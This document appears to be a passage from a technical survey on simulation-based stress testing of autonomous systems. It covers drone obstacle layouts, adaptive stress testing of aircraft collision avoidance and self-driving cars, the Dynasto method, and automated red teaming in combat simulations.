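The errors are root mean squares. In 375 of the 900 layouts (42%) simulated across the three competition missions, the drone came within 1.5 m of a box. Shrinah and colleagues calculate that, under the competition's scoring, the method would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026.

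The fourfold gain over random layouts does not count the training runs. With them included, the method used 3,616 runs to find 375 failures in the competition missions, or about 10%, the same rate as random layouts. Adding the 265 failures found among the training layouts raises the share to 18%. The method becomes worthwhile when testers reuse the network on many missions, since the share rises with each one. The 10% rate for random layouts was measured only on the reference mission, so their rate on the other three is unknown.

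### When the symmetry fails

On CS2 and CS5 the typical error is nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold itself. Shrinah and colleagues attribute this to the additional legs, because the drone can meet the same boxes again on another leg, which never happens in the training data. The order of the errors in the table fits this explanation. But some of the increase over the reference mission probably comes from how the program chooses layouts to test. It picks those with the shortest predicted distances, which include many where the network's prediction was too short, so the errors would be larger on the chosen layouts even if the symmetry were perfect.

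The method shifts and rotates layouts but does not mirror them. If the drone flew mirrored paths through mirrored layouts, mirroring each layout about the flight path would double the training data without another simulation. It would be worth simulating a few mirrored pairs first to check this, because the steering network that drove perfectly on its training track failed every run on the mirror image.

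Whether a symmetry holds depends on what else is in the scenario:

| Condition | Shifted layout | Rotated layout | Mirrored layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wind | Equivalent | Different | Equivalent only if the wind blows along the leg |
| Low sun | Equivalent | Different | Equivalent only if the sun is straight ahead or behind |
| Camera mounted to one side | Equivalent | Equivalent | Different |
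| Jamming transmitter at a fixed place | Different | Different | Equivalent only if the transmitter is in line with the leg |
| Another leg near the boxes | Different | Different | Different |

Shifted and rotated layouts remain equivalent to the original when the camera is off-centre, because the camera moves and turns with the drone. In wind, a rotated layout is no longer equivalent, since the wind keeps its direction when the layout turns. Testers could fix this by giving the network two more inputs, the wind's speed and its direction relative to the leg. A layout rotated together with the wind would then be equivalent to the original, but the training runs would have to cover twelve dimensions instead of ten.

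The symmetry can also hide a lack of variety. Under the 2026 rules, the symmetry method had the most varied boxes of the four programs on every mission, but it ranked third or last for variety of flight paths. The drone kept flying similar routes around different boxes. One competitor, TLQD, had far more varied flights, but only 21 of its layouts were critical, against 58 for the symmetry method. Shrinah and colleagues suspect that their boxes were too small and stood in too narrow a zone around the leg, though they did not test this.

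### Conditions that no entrant can vary

Arranging boxes cannot produce a gust of wind, a moving vehicle, a dark night or a jammed satellite signal. It also cannot produce a cable strung across the route, because every box has to stand on the ground.

Wind is represented only indirectly, by the 1.5 m threshold, which is partly a margin for sudden changes such as gusts. Cataffo (2026) simulated PX4 missions at six wind strengths, and in a delivery mission the typical position error stayed below 0.4 m at the first five, well within that margin. However, Cataffo used a different drone, and an average error is a poor guide to the error in the worst gust beside a wall.

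For a military drone, jamming is probably the most important omission, because an opponent can choose where to cause it. A jammed drone can still see the boxes, but it may misjudge where its goal is and turn towards the wrong side of them. Darkness and cables matter to drones that fly low at night to avoid detection, and moving objects matter to those that work near vehicles or other aircraft. Wind affects civilian drones as much as military ones.

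In 2024 the organisers planned to add wind, lighting, trees and buildings in later editions, but the 2026 call still lets programs change only the size and placement of objects. The competition's test software could support more, since its documentation, Aerialist's *UAV Test Bench*, lists wind and lighting among a test's settings. The *UAV Testing Competition Dataset*, a collection of simulated PX4 flights, stores wind speed, direction and gusts alongside the box positions.

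Even so, no published study appears to have searched over any of the five conditions together with the boxes in this setup. The closest work uses other setups or leaves out the search:

- Abbyasov, Imamov and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a weather plugin in Gazebo*, study how wind affects a PX4 drone in the simulator that the competition uses.
- *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports 1,024 simulated flights among obstacles in changing wind, with a different simulator and a drone that detects obstacles by laser. The winds and maps came from a fixed set.
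- *Angle Robustness Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation in GNSS-Denied Scenarios* (2024) tests navigation without satellite signals under simulated wind, rain, snow, fog and glare, but the drone flies over satellite images with no boxes in its way.

Steady wind would be the easiest condition to add, because two numbers describe it for the whole flight. Jamming is harder to encode because the position error it causes can grow, jump or disappear while the drone is between the boxes. A search would need a way to vary that error during the flight.

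## Sensor noise and opponent moves chosen step by step

Testers can encode a disturbance that changes during a run, such as the position error of a jammed drone, as one number for the whole run or as a disturbance sequence, which has a separate value for every time step. The single number might be the typical size of the error, with the simulator's random number generator filling in the details. Testers have the same choice for the moves of a pedestrian or another driver. One number is easy to search over, but the search will almost never find a failure that requires a particular series of events. A disturbance sequence can represent that series, but it adds hundreds of parameters to the search.

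### One noise level for the whole run

Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead ten times a second. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error, and the standard deviation σ is the only noise parameter. As in the underwater noise study, the boundary becomes a zone in which the probability of failure rises from near 0 to near 1. Testers have to estimate this probability by repeating runs, and a few repeats give a poor estimate. If a scenario fails 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all succeed.

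Suppose also that the software smooths its measurements, so a single error does no harm. It brakes too late only if ten successive errors each make the gap look longer by at least one standard deviation. The probability of one such error is 15.9%, and the probability of ten in a row is 0.159¹⁰, or about one in 100 million. A run with 100 measurements has 91 places where the streak could begin, but the chance per run is still below one in a million.

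Raising the noise level σ helps only to a limited extent. If σ is 0.5 m and the failure needs ten errors in a row of at least 0.5 m, doubling σ to 1 m raises the chance of a given streak to about 1 in 130,000. No value of σ can raise it above 1 in 1,024, because half of all errors make the gap look shorter. A search over σ would also tend towards a sensor far worse than the one on the car. A sequence encoding stores the ten errors as ten entries of the vector, so the search can set them directly.

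An encoding can also lie between the two. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models*, describe a fault by its value and the moment it begins. With 50 options for each, there are 2,500 possible faults per traffic situation, or 47,500 across their 19 car-following and cut-in situations. They simulated a fraction of these and predicted the rest with a statistical model. Describing the ten-error streak this way would take a third number, for its duration. Three numbers are easy to search and to read, but they cannot express an error that comes and goes. This encoding suits testers who already know the shape of the disturbance they want to test.

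### Adaptive stress testing

A sequence with one error for each of 100 steps has 100 parameters, far too many for uniform sampling. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, make the search practical by building the sequence one step at a time. At each step a learning program chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust or a pilot's command, and the simulator advances to the next state. The method also needs a probability model p(x | s), which gives the likelihood of each disturbance in state s. The aim is to find the likeliest sequence that ends in failure:

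maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), with a failure as the final state

The program learns from rewards:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | Minus the miss distance |

The log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole run, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total. Until the search finds its first failure, the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft stayed, serves as a graded score.

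If errors are normally distributed, one of z standard deviations has a penalty of z²/2 compared with no error. Ten errors of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 5, about the same as a single error of 3.2 standard deviations. Ten random errors also have a total penalty of 5 on average, because the score does not depend on whether they point in the same direction. The score therefore ranks individual sequences but does not give the probability of a failure, which also depends on how many sequences lead to one.

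Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, but real sensor errors often persist. If each error had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, ten equal errors of one standard deviation would lower the log-likelihood by only about 0.7 relative to ten zero errors, compared with 5 if the errors were independent. Testers who use the independent model for a drifting sensor will greatly underestimate how likely such a streak is.

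### Searching a tree of random seeds

Lee and colleagues choose the disturbances with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is the beginning of a sequence, and each run has four stages:

1. Starting from the root, the program repeatedly picks a next step. It either tries a new one or takes the known one with the highest value of Q + c · √(ln N / n). Here Q is the average reward after that step, N counts the visits to the node, n counts the uses of the step, and c sets how strongly the program favours rarely tried steps.
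2. When it reaches a beginning that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It completes the run with random disturbances.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

The program pools what it learns from sequences with the same beginning, so it runs more simulations that start with a promising first ten seconds. A genetic algorithm that treats the sequence as a flat list of numbers does not use these shared beginnings.

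The team tested a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, save or restore. Their search therefore picks a random seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start.

Seeds would work badly as an encoding for a sampler that expects neighbouring values to give similar results. Seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated disturbances, just as consecutive numbers don't indicate nearby cells when testers number a map's cells at random. Tree search still works because it compares the rewards that followed each seed, not the seeds themselves. However, it cannot improve a good disturbance by changing it slightly and can only draw a new one.

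### Two or three aircraft on converging paths

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large airliners. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their height when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically.

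The search could vary each pilot's commanded acceleration, climb rate and turn rate in each of up to 50 one-second steps. That makes up to 300 values for two aircraft and 450 for three, although during an advisory the climb rate followed the system's instruction. Lee and colleagues held everything else fixed. Each search used a single starting position, the sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed perfectly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one.

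| Encounters searched | Runs per encounter | Encounters with a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with two aircraft | 2,000 | 18 |
| 100 with three aircraft | 1,000 | 25 |

With the same computing time, plain random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether a near collision was impossible from the starting conditions or the search missed one.

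The three-aircraft search found a weakness in the design. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In some encounters all three received contradictory messages and then the same climb rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. Many of the other near collisions required behaviour that Lee and colleagues consider extremely rare, such as a pilot steering hard against an instruction before obeying it.

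With perfect sensors, no search could find a near collision caused by a radar error. The three-aircraft encounters always began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre, and Lee and colleagues say this is why they saw no failures from high turn rates in those encounters. Such failures did appear with two aircraft, whose starting positions came from a model based on radar recordings. The search could choose hundreds of values during the run, but this did not make up for the narrower choice of starting conditions.

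The likelihoods also depend on the pilot model. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before its first instruction, but the simulator leaves out the effect of these warnings. Sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are therefore even rarer than the simulator estimates.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and searched for sequences in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starts, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 starts, and 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starts. This agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer. Both simulators received the same seeds, but once the two systems gave different instructions, the same seed could produce different pilot commands, so the comparison is less controlled than replaying one fixed encounter with both systems.

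### A pedestrian with 600 values

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles (40 km) per hour. Each pedestrian has six values per step: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position and speed. Over 100 steps, that makes 600 values for one pedestrian and 1,200 for two.

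They compared tree search over seeds with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network observes the positions and speeds and proposes all the values for the next step. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Score, tree search | Score, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
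| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues' claim that the network needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did holds for the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43%. Each tree search figure is the average for a single search multiplied by 100, to allow for the repeats needed to be confident in the result. Without that multiplication, tree search needed about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the second scenario, far fewer than the network, and the network's advantage in the other two falls to factors of about 6 and 16.

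The network's better scores come partly from the encoding. A single seed sets the moves of both pedestrians, so tree search cannot keep a good path for one while changing the other's. Seeds also give every sensor error some small random value, whereas the network can bring the errors close to zero. With the errors removed from its score, tree search reaches −71, −15 and −104.

The search hardly needed a sequence of moves to find the failure in the second scenario. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the car starts 35 m from the crossing at 11.2 m/s, so it arrives after about three seconds. A pedestrian walking straight ahead at 1.4 m/s covers 4.4 m in that time and is then in the middle of the lane. The car's software ignores pedestrians until they step onto the road, which leaves it too little time to brake. A search over one parameter, the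 starting distance, could have found this flaw. The same pedestrian starting 2 m away would already have crossed the lane, so in that case the search had to bend the path towards the car.

The scores have a further problem. Koren and colleagues do not use the log-likelihood, but charge each step log(1 + M), where M measures how many standard deviations the disturbance lies from the expected one. For a single error per step, the two formulas rank the streak differently:

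| Disturbance | Cost as z²/2 | Cost as log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten errors of one standard deviation | 5 | 6.9 |
| One error of ten standard deviations | 50 | 2.4 |

Under a normal distribution the streak is far more likely, but the study's formula penalizes the single enormous error less. This reward biases the search against long runs of small errors, which are the failures that a noise sequence is best suited to finding. The collisions the search returns also may not be the most likely ones under the study's own pedestrian model. The 2020 formulation uses M itself as the penalty, so both disturbances get a penalty of 10.

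### Crashes that no car could avoid

A search that controls another road user's every move can usually force a collision. In the first and third crossing scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues write that such collisions don't show how to improve the software. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran a search with two cars and two pedestrians. It kept finding one kind of failure, in which the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

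The first answer to this objection is to rank failures by likelihood. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, so finding the likely failures matters more than knowing whether a failure exists. But the bonus for reaching a failure outweighs any penalty for low likelihood, so if every collision the search can reach is unfair, the method returns the most likely of them.

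The other answer is to change what counts as a failure. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and the correct reaction when a distance becomes unsafe. They counted a collision only if the car had broken these rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. They trained one search with the usual reward and one with this requirement, and drew 1,000 sequences from each. With the usual reward, the car was not to blame in the most common type of collision. With the requirement, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them.

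In one of these collisions, sensor errors led the car to keep driving as the pedestrian walked out in front of it. The encoding in the earlier crossing study could represent such a failure, but the likeliest collisions it found contained almost no sensor error, because moving the pedestrian reduced the likelihood less. A search can therefore miss a flaw in how the software handles noisy measurements when other collisions are easier to produce. Besides changing the rule, testers could keep the pedestrian's path fixed and let the search vary only the sensor errors.

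Corso and colleagues give a range of 0 to 1 for the sensor errors. If that range is literal, the search could shift each measured position and speed in only one direction. For example, it could make a pedestrian seem further along the road than they were, but never less far along.

### Dynasto: first the moves, then the starts

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, presented in March 2026) builds a similar rule into the search and addresses the fixed starting position. The car under test shares a two-lane motorway with one other vehicle, the opponent. At each of up to 40 steps, the opponent changes lane to the left or right, speeds up, slows down or does nothing. That allows 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, sequences of moves from each starting position.

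Dynasto has a budget of 4,000 test runs. In the first 3,000, a neural network learns to drive the opponent by reinforcement learning, always from similar starts, with both vehicles at 25 m/s. In the remaining 1,000, a genetic algorithm searches over 11 values: the position, lane, target lane, heading and speed of each vehicle, and the index of a recorded failure. The opponent then replays its moves from that failure, while the car under test reacts as usual.

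The paper's Table II gives the opponent's starting position a minimum of 395 and a maximum of 364. The minimum is probably a misprint for 295, the lower limit in the first stage. If so, the opponent can start from 9 m behind the car to 117 m ahead, compared with 32 to 80 m ahead in training. The starting speeds can now vary from 20 to 29 m/s.

A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the opponent

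- cut in closer than a safe distance,
- braked in the car's lane closer than that distance, or
- accelerated behind the car in the same lane.

These rules cover four highway situations from ISO 34502. The network earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one, depending on how far it fell short of the safe distance. With both vehicles braking at up to 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 s, the distance behind a vehicle ahead is

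d = (v_car² − v_opp²) / 10 + 0.2 · v_car + 5 m

At equal speeds of 25 m/s, this gives 10 m. For the cut-in from the UN regulation, with a car at 60 km/h and another entering its lane at 30 km/h, it gives about 29 m. Dynasto would therefore discard a collision after a cut-in at 12 m, although the regulation treats that collision as preventable. The formula is stricter because it allows for the vehicle ahead braking to a stop, whereas the regulation assumes that it keeps its speed.

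As written, the rules also apply to the whole run up to the collision, so one early unsafe move by the opponent disqualifies a later collision that the car alone caused.

### What the extra starting positions add

According to the abstract, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained opponent alone with the same budget. In a second comparison, Humeniuk and colleagues reported a gain of about 78% for one of the two driving programs they tested. Roughly 200 distinct failures per program fell into about 12 patterns, such as unsafe lane changes and failing to brake when the vehicle ahead slowed.

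The team also replaced the genetic algorithm with random choices of the 11 values, which helps to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the starting conditions. Random choice found fewer failures, and for one driving program the algorithm's lead was 31%. But random choice found only about 10% fewer failure patterns, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the added variety therefore seems to come from letting the starting conditions vary, and less from how they are searched.

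Humeniuk and colleagues also tried training the opponent and varying the starts at the same time. This did better than training the opponent alone for the first driving program but not for the second. They consider the two-stage method more consistent because it changes one thing at a time.

The second stage also misses some failures, because it replays only moves that caused a failure in the first. A series of moves that is harmless from 32 to 80 m ahead but dangerous from alongside never enters the collection. The number that identifies each recorded failure is also as arbitrary as a random seed, so a small change to it can select a completely different series of moves.

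The test is simple, with two lanes, one opponent and a two-dimensional simulator called HighwayEnv. The car receives exact positions and speeds, so sensor errors are fixed at zero. Both driving programs are small networks trained for only 8,000 steps, so their failures are a poor guide to those of a mature driving system.

### Replaying moves or reacting to the car

An open-loop opponent replays a fixed sequence of moves. A reacting opponent chooses each move after seeing what the car has done. If the starting position and software version are fixed and the simulator has no uncontrolled randomness, both can reach the same runs, because a reacting opponent's moves can be recorded and replayed.

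A recorded opponent and one that reacts to the car can give different results once something in the test changes. Suppose a recorded opponent brakes after four seconds, when the car is 15 m behind, and the car hits it. The developers then release a version that drives 5 m/s slower. After four seconds it is 35 m behind, so the same braking causes no collision and the test passes. The new version may still fail to brake in time from 15 m. A reacting opponent could test this by waiting until the car was that close before braking.

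Letting the opponent react does not help if its reward counts invalid collisions. Humeniuk and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm that fixed all the opponent's moves in advance with a reacting opponent from an earlier study, which earned a reward for every collision, valid or not. The fixed sequences produced more valid failures. The team's own reacting opponent, which earned the collision reward only for valid collisions, then beat the fixed sequences on both driving programs.

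A search can also let ordinary driving software decide how an opponent reacts and only adjust the software's commands. Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT*, simulated two racing cars that both ran the same planning software. Once a second, the search made the opponent drive 20% faster or 20% slower than its planner had commanded. The search therefore chose between two options each second, compared with six numbers per step for the pedestrian.

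Their search maps each explored state by how far the tested car has come around the track and how far ahead the opponent is. It repeatedly picks a random point on the map, returns to the nearest explored state and continues from there with both choices. For one planner, it found 52 distinct crashes, compared with 21 for random choices. The random runs found few crashes in the second half of the track, probably because many had already ended in the early bends. Continuing from a saved state avoids this problem, but it requires a simulator that can save and reload its state, which Lee and colleagues did not have for ACAS X.

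Bak and colleagues argue that it is clear which software is at fault, since both cars run the same program. This is not quite true, because the opponent drives at speeds its planner did not choose and may crash for that reason. The 20% limit serves as a validity constraint by keeping the opponent close to normal driving, but it also prevents the opponent from deliberately blocking, braking hard or swerving unless its own planner does so. This may be enough for a race between similar cars, but an enemy in a combat simulation has good reason to do what the planner would not, and some testers evolve the enemy's behaviour instead.

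## Combat simulations with fixed and evolving scenario structure

Analysts who plan operations and buy weapons simulate whole engagements between their own force and an enemy's. The enemy can send more boats, split them into groups or add a decoy. Each group may need its own route, so these choices change how many numbers are needed to describe the scenario, but an ordinary parameter vector has a fixed length. Some analysts keep a fixed list of factors and sample their ranges evenly. Others let the search add factors as it runs.

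### From a commander's question to a file

In 2018 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), which writes standards for linking simulators, published a guideline that divides scenario development into three stages. The sponsor of a study first describes the operational scenario in military terms, for example a convoy that has to pass a strait where the enemy keeps fast attack boats. Simulation specialists then expand it into a conceptual scenario by adding what their models need, such as the number of boats, their sensors and the weather. The executable scenario is the version that the simulators can load and run.

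These stages resemble the functional, logical and concrete scenarios of automated driving, but the middle stages differ. A logical scenario defines a search space, whereas a conceptual scenario can describe a single battle in great detail without giving any ranges. Analysts who want to search must still decide which details may vary and by how much.

SISO also maintains file formats for the last stage. The Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL) records the situation at the start: the opposing sides, their units and equipment, the units' positions, the weather and the markings on the commander's map. C2SIM, a later standard, adds the orders units receive and the reports they send back. Pullen and Corona describe it as a way for coalition members to connect their national command systems and simulations.

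Neither format records how a unit carries out its orders. Suppose a file places a platoon south of a river with orders to take a bridge by six o'clock. One simulator may send the platoon along the road and another through the woods, because each has its own models of movement, detection and fire. In the notation of the earlier chapters, the file supplies x and the simulator supplies most of g, so the same file can produce different battles in different simulators.

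Analysts could search over such a file directly instead of over a fixed-length vector. A vector describing twelve units, each with a starting position, a start time and a route of three waypoints, has 12 × 9 = 108 numbers. It has no room for a thirteenth unit or a fourth waypoint, but the file can include them.

### Data farming with a fixed list of factors

Most studies use far fewer numbers. In the late 1990s a US Marine Corps project promoted data farming, in which analysts run a simple, fast combat model thousands of times while varying chosen factors. They look for patterns across all the results rather than trying to predict one battle. MANA, a model from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency, became a common choice. Its soldiers, vehicles and boats are agents that move over a map according to a few numerical weights, such as how strongly each is drawn to its next waypoint or repelled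 by enemies.

A grid over the factors soon becomes too large. Four factors with nine values each give 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations, and analysts repeat each one many times because detections and hits are random. A Latin hypercube needs only nine combinations, using each value of every factor exactly once. The quality of the design depends on how it combines the values of different factors.

The following design varies four factors in an attack by small boats on a guarded anchorage:

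| Combination | Attacking boats | Their speed (knots) | Defenders' detection range (km) | Defenders' chance of a hit per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 25 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 8 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 4 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 2 | 27.5 | 3.5 | 0.20 |

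If the nine values of each factor are numbered from −4 to 4, the first four combinations have levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 for boats and 2, −1, 4 and −3 for speed. The products are 2, −2, 12 and −12, which sum to zero. The last four combinations reverse the signs of the first four and give the same products, so boats and speed are uncorrelated over the whole table. The same is true of every other pair of columns, and statisticians call such a design orthogonal. If the number of boats and their speed had risen together, the analysts could not have told which one got the attackers through.

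Exact orthogonality limits how many factors fit into a given number of combinations. Thomas Cioppa and Thomas Lucas, whose work came out of the US Naval Postgraduate School, accepted small correlations in exchange for more factors and a more even spread. Their nearly orthogonal Latin hypercubes come in these sizes:

| Factors, up to | Combinations needed | Combinations in a grid with only two values per factor |
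|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 128 |
| 11 | 33 | 2,048 |
| 16 | 65 | 65,536 |
| 22 | 129 | 4,194,304 |
| 29 | 257 | 536,870,912 |

A study with 22 factors and 100 repeats takes 12,900 runs. The analysts fit a simple statistical model to the results, such as a regression or a classification tree, to identify which factors matter and roughly where the outcome changes.

The savings depend on outcomes changing smoothly as the factors change. The nine-row table covers only 9 of the 81 possible pairings of boat count and speed, and it has no run in which ten fast boats face defenders who can see only 1 km. The statistical model fills these gaps by interpolation or extrapolation. If a failure occurs only when three factors each lie in one particular tenth of their ranges, a design of 257 combinations has about a one in four chance of including it. Unlike an adaptive sampler, a Latin hypercube cannot add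 runs where the outcome changes.

More runs would fill those gaps, but they cannot reveal anything outside the list of factors. The table's first factor sets the number of boats, but the encoding gives all of them one route. Adding boats therefore only makes the same attack larger, and no row sends five boats north and five south. To include such a row, the analysts would have to think of adding a second route, with its own coordinates, to the list before the first run.

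### Searching for the enemy's plan

In automated red teaming, analysts use an optimiser to play the enemy. Military planners call their own side Blue and the enemy Red, and a red team is a group that attacks a plan to find its weak points. Researchers at Singapore's DSO National Laboratories built a framework that automates part of this work with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm proposes Red waypoints and behaviour weights, MANA simulates the battle several times, and the proposals that do the most damage to Blue become the parents of the next batch.

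A group of boats with a starting point, one waypoint, an end point and four weights takes ten numbers. The waypoints behave well as parameters, because moving one by 100 metres usually shifts the route only slightly. The weights are more awkward. In simplified form, an agent rates each possible step by

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · (reduction in distance to object i)

and takes the step with the highest score. Let the weight for the next waypoint be 60 and the weight for a Blue patrol boat be −80. A step that brings the agent one unit closer to both scores 60 − 80 = −20, which is worse than standing still. With −40 instead of −80, the same step scores 20 and the agent presses on past the patrol. The agent's behaviour switches when the patrol weight passes −60, and changes on either side of that value may do nothing.

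Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best step unchanged, so the pairs (60, −80) and (30, −40) describe the same enemy. An algorithm that rewards variety by the distance between weight vectors would still count them as two tactics. Dividing the weights by their largest absolute value before comparing them removes this duplication.

### Letting the structure change

Researchers who used automated red teaming to test security procedures found that varying only parameter settings gave them too little flexibility. They proposed that the search also change the structure of the agents, as in genetic programming, which evolves small programs instead of lists of numbers. James Decraene and colleagues in Singapore later applied the idea to MANA and let the algorithm change features such as the number of waypoints or agents.

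A small calculation shows what a search can gain this way. One patrol boat waits in the middle of an 8 km line in front of an anchorage. Attackers start 6 km out and head straight for the line at 30 km/h, so they need 12 minutes. The patrol boat travels at 40 km/h, sees everything and stops any group it reaches.

If all the attackers take one route, the patrol boat stops them at least 2.5 km short of the line, wherever they aim and however many they are. A search over the number of boats and the position of the route would report that the defence always holds. Now let the attackers form two groups on parallel routes, placed evenly on either side of the middle:

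| Distance between the two routes | How close the second group gets to the line |
|---|---|
| 0 km | 3.4 km |
| 1 km | 2.3 km |
| 2 km | 1.1 km |
| 3 km | It gets through |

The patrol boat has to catch one group and then chase the other, and it arrives too late once the separation reaches about 2.9 km. An encoding with two routes can express this tactic with two boats, but an encoding with a single route cannot express it even with ten.

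An algorithm that changes structure would typically reach the second route by copying a group and altering the copy. At first both groups follow the same route, so the battle ends as before. If the score records only whether an attacker reached the line, the copy doesn't improve it until the routes are almost 3 km apart, and the algorithm may well delete the copy before then. If the score records how close the last attacker came, it improves with each extra kilometre between the routes. A newly added part is often useless until the search has adjusted it, so graded scores matter even more when the structure can change than in a search of fixed length.

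Variable length causes other difficulties. If one parent has a route of two waypoints and the other a route of five, cutting both vectors at the same place can join the coordinates of one group to the weights of another. Swapping whole groups avoids this but never mixes the details of two routes. The search space also grows quickly. One group with one waypoint takes 10 numbers to encode, while three groups with three waypoints each take 42, and the algorithm may have to search both spaces within one simulation budget.

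The algorithm can also win by adding boats, but the planners learn nothing new from that. They can prevent it with a validity constraint on resources, for example a total of six boats that Red may divide as it likes. Any improvement then has to come from how Red uses its boats. To measure what variable structure adds, the analysts would run the fixed and variable encodings with the same force limit, scores and number of battles.

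### A defender that grows its own manoeuvres

Evolving structure can also improve the software that drives a vehicle. Kavetsky and Gupta (2010), in *Developing Autonomy for Unmanned Surface Vehicles by Using Virtual Environments*, describe a US Navy-funded project in which an unmanned boat protects an oil tanker by getting in an intruder's way. They contrast their approach with classical optimisation, in which the designer knows the number and arrangement of the parts in advance.

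The boat's decision rules consist of a default controller, written as a decision tree, and a collection of special manoeuvres for particular situations. A program improves them in a loop:

1. It simulates many encounters and collects the situations in which the boat failed.
2. It looks for an earlier situation from which one well-chosen manoeuvre would avoid the largest number of these failures.
3. It evolves a manoeuvre for that situation by genetic programming, combining commands and adjusting their parameters.
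4. It adds the manoeuvre to the collection and starts again.

The collection grows as the failures require, so nobody has to choose its length beforehand. However, each manoeuvre can use only the commands that the designers supplied. A command to take up a position, for instance, has five parameters: two place the boat relative to the intruder, two describe an area in which it slows down to block, and one sets how long the command lasts. The search cannot find a tactic that needs another kind of command, however large the trees become.

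The evolved rules did better in simulation than the project's hand-written rules, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the changing structure. That would require comparing the evolved rules with an optimiser that tuned a fixed set of manoeuvres over the same number of runs. The search needed fast simulation, so the program used a simplified boat that could only move forwards, move sideways and turn. The project's detailed model adds the boat's other motions and disturbances from its surroundings, and a manoeuvre that depends on exact timing may fail there.

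Testers could reverse the method by keeping the defender's software fixed and growing the intruder's manoeuvres. From each failure of the defender, they would then get a short sequence of intruder commands to read and replay. The project already used an intruder whose deceptive attacks came close to those of human players, so that the defending boat could not succeed by learning a regular pattern.

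### From force plans to autonomy software

Automated red teaming in MANA tests a plan. Both sides follow simple rules, and when Red gets through, planners learn that their patrol routes or force size leave a gap under those rules. To find out whether the software of a real unmanned patrol boat would fail to detect a second Red group, miscalculate its course or stall between two targets, testers have to run that software in the simulation in place of Blue's rules.

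Autonomy testing can have the same problem of fixed structure, since RAPT's search could move its obstacles and barriers but never add one. However, autonomy software runs more slowly than MANA, and evolution may need tens of thousands of battles, which is too many for slow software. Testers can search for promising structures in the fast model first and then rerun a few of them with the real software. Like the network that copied the RAPT vehicle's software, this shortcut can miss failures that only the real software has, such as errors of perception.

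In combat simulations, a rule against unfair collisions, like the one in the pedestrian tests, would remove the cases that matter most, because a military opponent tries to cause failures. Testers can instead limit the number and speed of the enemy's boats and what the enemy can see. If the search assumes an enemy who knows the exact patrol route, it may find a devastating attack that no real enemy could plan.

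### Pentagon rules on the factors in a simulation

US weapons programmes must follow two Department of Defense manuals that took effect on December 9, 2024. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies when programmes use simulation results in place of live data for the official record. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and refers testers who simulate them to the first manual.

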